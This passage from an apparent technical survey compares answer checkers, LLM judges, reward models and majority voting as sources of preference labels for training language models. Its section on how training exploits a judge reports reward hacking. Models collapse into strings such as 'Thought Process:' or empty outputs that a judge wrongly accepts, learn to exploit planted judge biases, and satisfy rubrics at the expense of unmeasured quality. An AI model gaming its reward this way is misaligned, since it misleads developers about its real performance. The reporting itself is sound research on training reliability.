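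The same paper shows how these errors affect training. Four models were trained with GRPO, using rewards from the checker, from the judge, or from the checker with the judge rechecking a sample of the failures. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Checker | Judge | Checker, with some failures rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% |
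| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% |

The checker beat the judge for every model, and training on the judge's rewards left the Llama model worse than before. Even having the judge recheck only the answers the checker had failed lowered the average score for three of the four models, presumably because the judge accepted some answers that the checker had correctly rejected. The rechecks were more useful for estimating how often the checker wrongly failed an answer. When Cai and colleagues used this estimate to adjust the updates, all four models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker alone.

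### How larger judges do

Larger judges also tend to accept responses they should reject, although not all do. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, describe a test in which each response was only a punctuation mark or a stock opening, such as a promise to reason step by step. Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may accept such responses less often. The mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM had the opposite fault. In one test, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

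Judges are least reliable on strong models' mistakes and hard problems, where developers need them most. One judge that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong model's. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. As a model improves over successive rounds, such a judge would let more of the model's mistakes into the chosen set.

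Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share. In another study in the survey, nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. By the usual formula for equally correlated votes, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors.

In one set of experiments, judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved the model, while judges at 81% or less made it worse than before training. The error formulas for answer checkers also apply to judges. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong traces and the pass rate is 0.5, both labels are correct in 85% of pairs at 92% accuracy and in 66% at 81%. A judge that gives graded scores can do better if the developer keeps only pairs with a large score gap, since small gaps are more likely to be noise.

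### How training exploits a judge

In online training, a model can by chance produce an output that the judge wrongly accepts, and then learn to repeat it. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that ended up producing little more than "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs, because the judge accepted this opening as a solution. In another experiment, on MATH, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. Fine-tuning the judge on the strings it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a new search found other strings that it wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

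When researchers deliberately gave a judge one of eight biases, models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. Offline training slows this exploitation, as it does with an answer checker's errors, but repeated rounds with the same judge can still strengthen a bias.

Reward models often favour long answers. Lanchantin and colleagues saw this when they trained on chat requests with Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model, and responses grew longer throughout online and semi-online training. They kept the reward model but chose the version of the trained model with the highest reward after adjusting for length.

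A model can exploit errors in an answer checker too, as the "python" experiment showed. But when a mathematics checker compares an extracted answer with a stored one, the model has few ways to pass without giving that answer. A judge reads the whole response, so any part of it can influence the verdict.

### Letting the model vote

A developer without reference answers can label traces by how often the model reaches the same final answer. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, self-consistency preference optimization (ScPO), which Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model solves each problem several times, and a program groups the traces by final answer. A trace with the most common answer is chosen, and one with the least common answer is rejected.

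Voting works if wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model answers the friends problem correctly in 40% of traces and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. With enough samples, the vote will almost always favour 36, even though most traces are wrong. But if 45% of traces count Natalia as a fourth person and only 35% answer correctly, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. On hard problems, the model's most common answer can be a mistake that many traces share.

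ScPO's vote can reverse a pair when the right answer to a hard problem is the rarest one. ScPO then chooses a trace with a common mistake and rejects the one with the right answer. An answer checker almost never makes this error unless the reference answer is wrong.

Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when the most common answer is usually wrong, but this doesn't help ScPO, whose chosen trace always has the most common answer. In one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the most common answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start of online training, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose 64 traces contain 4 with the same wrong answer, 1 with the right answer and 59 with other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards 4 traces and wrongly withholds a reward from 1, so it is correct about the other 59, or 92%. ScPO's chosen trace would be wrong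 in this case, and for 63% of the problems in that study.

Majority voting is more accurate on easier problems. In one study, the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. A developer can improve the labels by keeping only problems where a large majority of traces agree, but this removes most of the hard problems and doesn't correct misconceptions that most traces share.

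Training on votes can raise accuracy considerably for a while. In one experiment on a small set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. In another study with larger training sets, every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse, and even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. This happens because training makes common answers more common, whether they are right or not. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising, since a model's answers can all match and still be wrong. In ScPO, a problem at least stops producing pairs once all the model's answers to it are the same.

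A few reference answers can prevent much of this damage. In one study, providing reference answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected those problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random. Where reference answers already exist, there is little reason to use votes instead. Yang and colleagues report that PCPO, which uses reference answers, beat ScPO across several models, although the two methods also differ in how they choose pairs and weight the loss.

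### Training on chat and mathematics together

Lanchantin and colleagues also compared reward-model labels with checked answers. They compared their online DPO run on NuminaMath problems, described earlier, with runs that started from the same Llama model but included chat data. For chat, they used requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and paired the responses that Athene-RM-8B scored highest and lowest. They also trained on math and chat one after the other, and on both at once. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

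| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8% | 61.2% |
| Both at once | 57.3% | 65.6% | 57.1% |

Training on chat alone lowered the MATH-500 score by 12.4 points. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 11.3 points, and training on both at once raised it by 9.9 and did slightly better on chat than chat training alone. When chat training followed mathematics training, the whole gain in mathematics disappeared. Training on mathematics after chat reversed the earlier loss, leaving the model 7.3 points above the untrained model on MATH-500, and raised the chat scores further.

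The prompts in these runs differed as well as the labels, so the results don't show that a reward model is a worse judge of mathematics than an answer checker. The chat run might have lost accuracy because it contained little mathematics. Repetition might also have contributed, since the run used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the run that went from mathematics to chat used 100,000 chat samples and ended with an even lower MATH-500 score. A direct test would be to label the same mathematics traces with the reward model and with the checker, then train on each set separately.

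The chat scores also need some caution because they come from GPT-4o's judgments and could reflect preferences that it shares with the reward model. AlpacaEval's length adjustment removes one shared bias but not the others. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that mathematics training helped because both chat benchmarks include some mathematics and code.

### What an answer check leaves out

People and judge models can compare responses to requests that have no reference answer, such as a letter of condolence, and most requests are of this kind. Even when a reference answer exists, checking against it gives a lucky guess the same label as a careful derivation, and doesn't measure whether a solution is rude, unsafe or too advanced for the reader. When all of a model's traces are right, answer checking can't produce a preference pair, but a judge can still prefer the clearest trace. Correctness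 labels had only a small effect in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which is another reason to consider other qualities.

A judge can also work from a rubric outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison between a weak judge and a panel of frontier models. On medical questions, the weak judge wrongly gave credit for 10.3% of the rubric items that responses had missed and wrongly withheld credit for 6.8% of the items they had met. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

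A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. During training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited rubric items that the response had not met rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share did not rise. Even then, judges comparing the responses without the rubric preferred the base model's for 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric did not mention.

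### How developers combine labels

Some developers use judge scores even for mathematics. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built in Japan that were fine-tuned and then trained with DPO, without reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote four responses. gpt-oss-120b scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and scored responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

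The developers filtered out doubtful pairs. For helpfulness, the best response had to score above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst; for safety, above 3 and at least 1 point higher. They also dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, about 10% of them from two mathematics collections.

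The helpfulness score combined correctness with usefulness, relevance, depth, creativity and specificity, so a tidy but wrong solution could in principle outscore a clumsy but correct one, as in the example with equal weights. Checking the final answer first would prevent this when a problem has a reliable reference answer. Judge scoring, like answer checking, can also produce too few pairs. The larger of the two mathematics collections gave 5,000 pairs when the model reasoned briefly but only 874 when it reasoned at length, probably because its four responses then seldom differed by 2 points.

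Other researchers score correctness separately. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, had a base model solve each of 450 mathematics problems with eight different strategies, such as working backwards from the goal. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model then scored every trace for correctness, efficiency and coherence. It also weighted the scores for each problem, consistently giving correctness the most weight. The combined score had a correlation of 0.85 with true correctness and 0.23 with length.

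Graded scores make preference pairs possible even when every trace is wrong. In this scheme, a trace with good reasoning and a small arithmetic slip scores about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores about 0.2. An answer checker fails both, so it yields no pairs for a problem with no correct trace. The graded scores have a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, which leaves more than a quarter of their variation unexplained. Some of that variation is intended, but some may be error. Mohsin and colleagues report gains of up to 6.6 points on benchmarks similar to the training data. Their method also teaches the model to choose a strategy and has it repair weak traces, so the gains can't be attributed to graded scores alone.

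A third approach uses a judge for one fault and an answer check for another. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two Qwen3 models adapted to reason in Cantonese. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model left its reasoning empty in 64.5% of responses. The developers sampled four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, had Gemini 3.5 Flash score them, and trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. The model started to write out its reasoning again, and its benchmark average rose from 48.99 to 59.18, recovering about half of what it had lost in fine-tuning.

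One rule for choosing pairs made the model worse at following instructions. The chosen response had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and nothing in the score rewarded following instructions. The benchmark told models to answer with a single letter. The share of responses that did so fell from 99% before fine-tuning to 70% after it, and then to 10% after DPO. In one set of 84 questions on Hong Kong law, 29 responses no longer began with a letter, so the benchmark's program could not read them properly.

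Cheng and colleagues then used GRPO with a reward that included a check of the task result:

$$R = m\,g\left(\tfrac{1}{2}r_t + \tfrac{1}{2}r_a\right)$$

r_t measures success at the task, and r_a averages three scores for the form and length of the response. The gate g is 0 if the reasoning block is missing or empty and 1 otherwise, and m falls towards 0 if the response is in the wrong language or script. Both multiply the bracketed terms, so a right answer in the wrong language can't get a high reward. But the bracketed part has the same value for a wrong answer with perfect form as for a right answer that scores 0 on form.

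After this stage, the larger model scored 73.16 on the benchmark, close to its 74.36 before fine-tuning, and now reasoned in Cantonese. The smaller model recovered only partly. Reinforcement learning added accuracy but took 441 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 1,256 for the larger one, compared with 14 and 115 for DPO.

### Choosing a label for each task

For mathematics with short, reliable reference answers, the answer check should decide between a right trace and a wrong one. A judge model can then assess what the check can't measure, for instance by picking the clearest of several right traces as the chosen side of the pair. If the clarity and correctness scores were added together instead, a clear enough wrong trace could outrank a right one. A judge can also recheck failed answers from problems with a high pass rate.

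Code needs tests for behaviour and a judge model or a person for qualities that tests miss, such as readability. A strong judge model with a rubric is better suited to medical or scientific explanations, and experts should read a sample in every round. They should compare whole responses as well as rubric items, so that they can notice what the rubric leaves out.

Tone, safety and creative writing depend on human preferences. People can label a small set of responses, and a judge or reward model can extend the labels to many more. The developer should keep some human comparisons out of the judge's training and retest the judge on them after each round. Majority votes among the model's answers are most useful for problems with short answers but no answer key, and only while the model is usually right. Before training on these votes, the developer can solve a few dozen of the problems with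 the largest majorities and count how often the majority is wrong.
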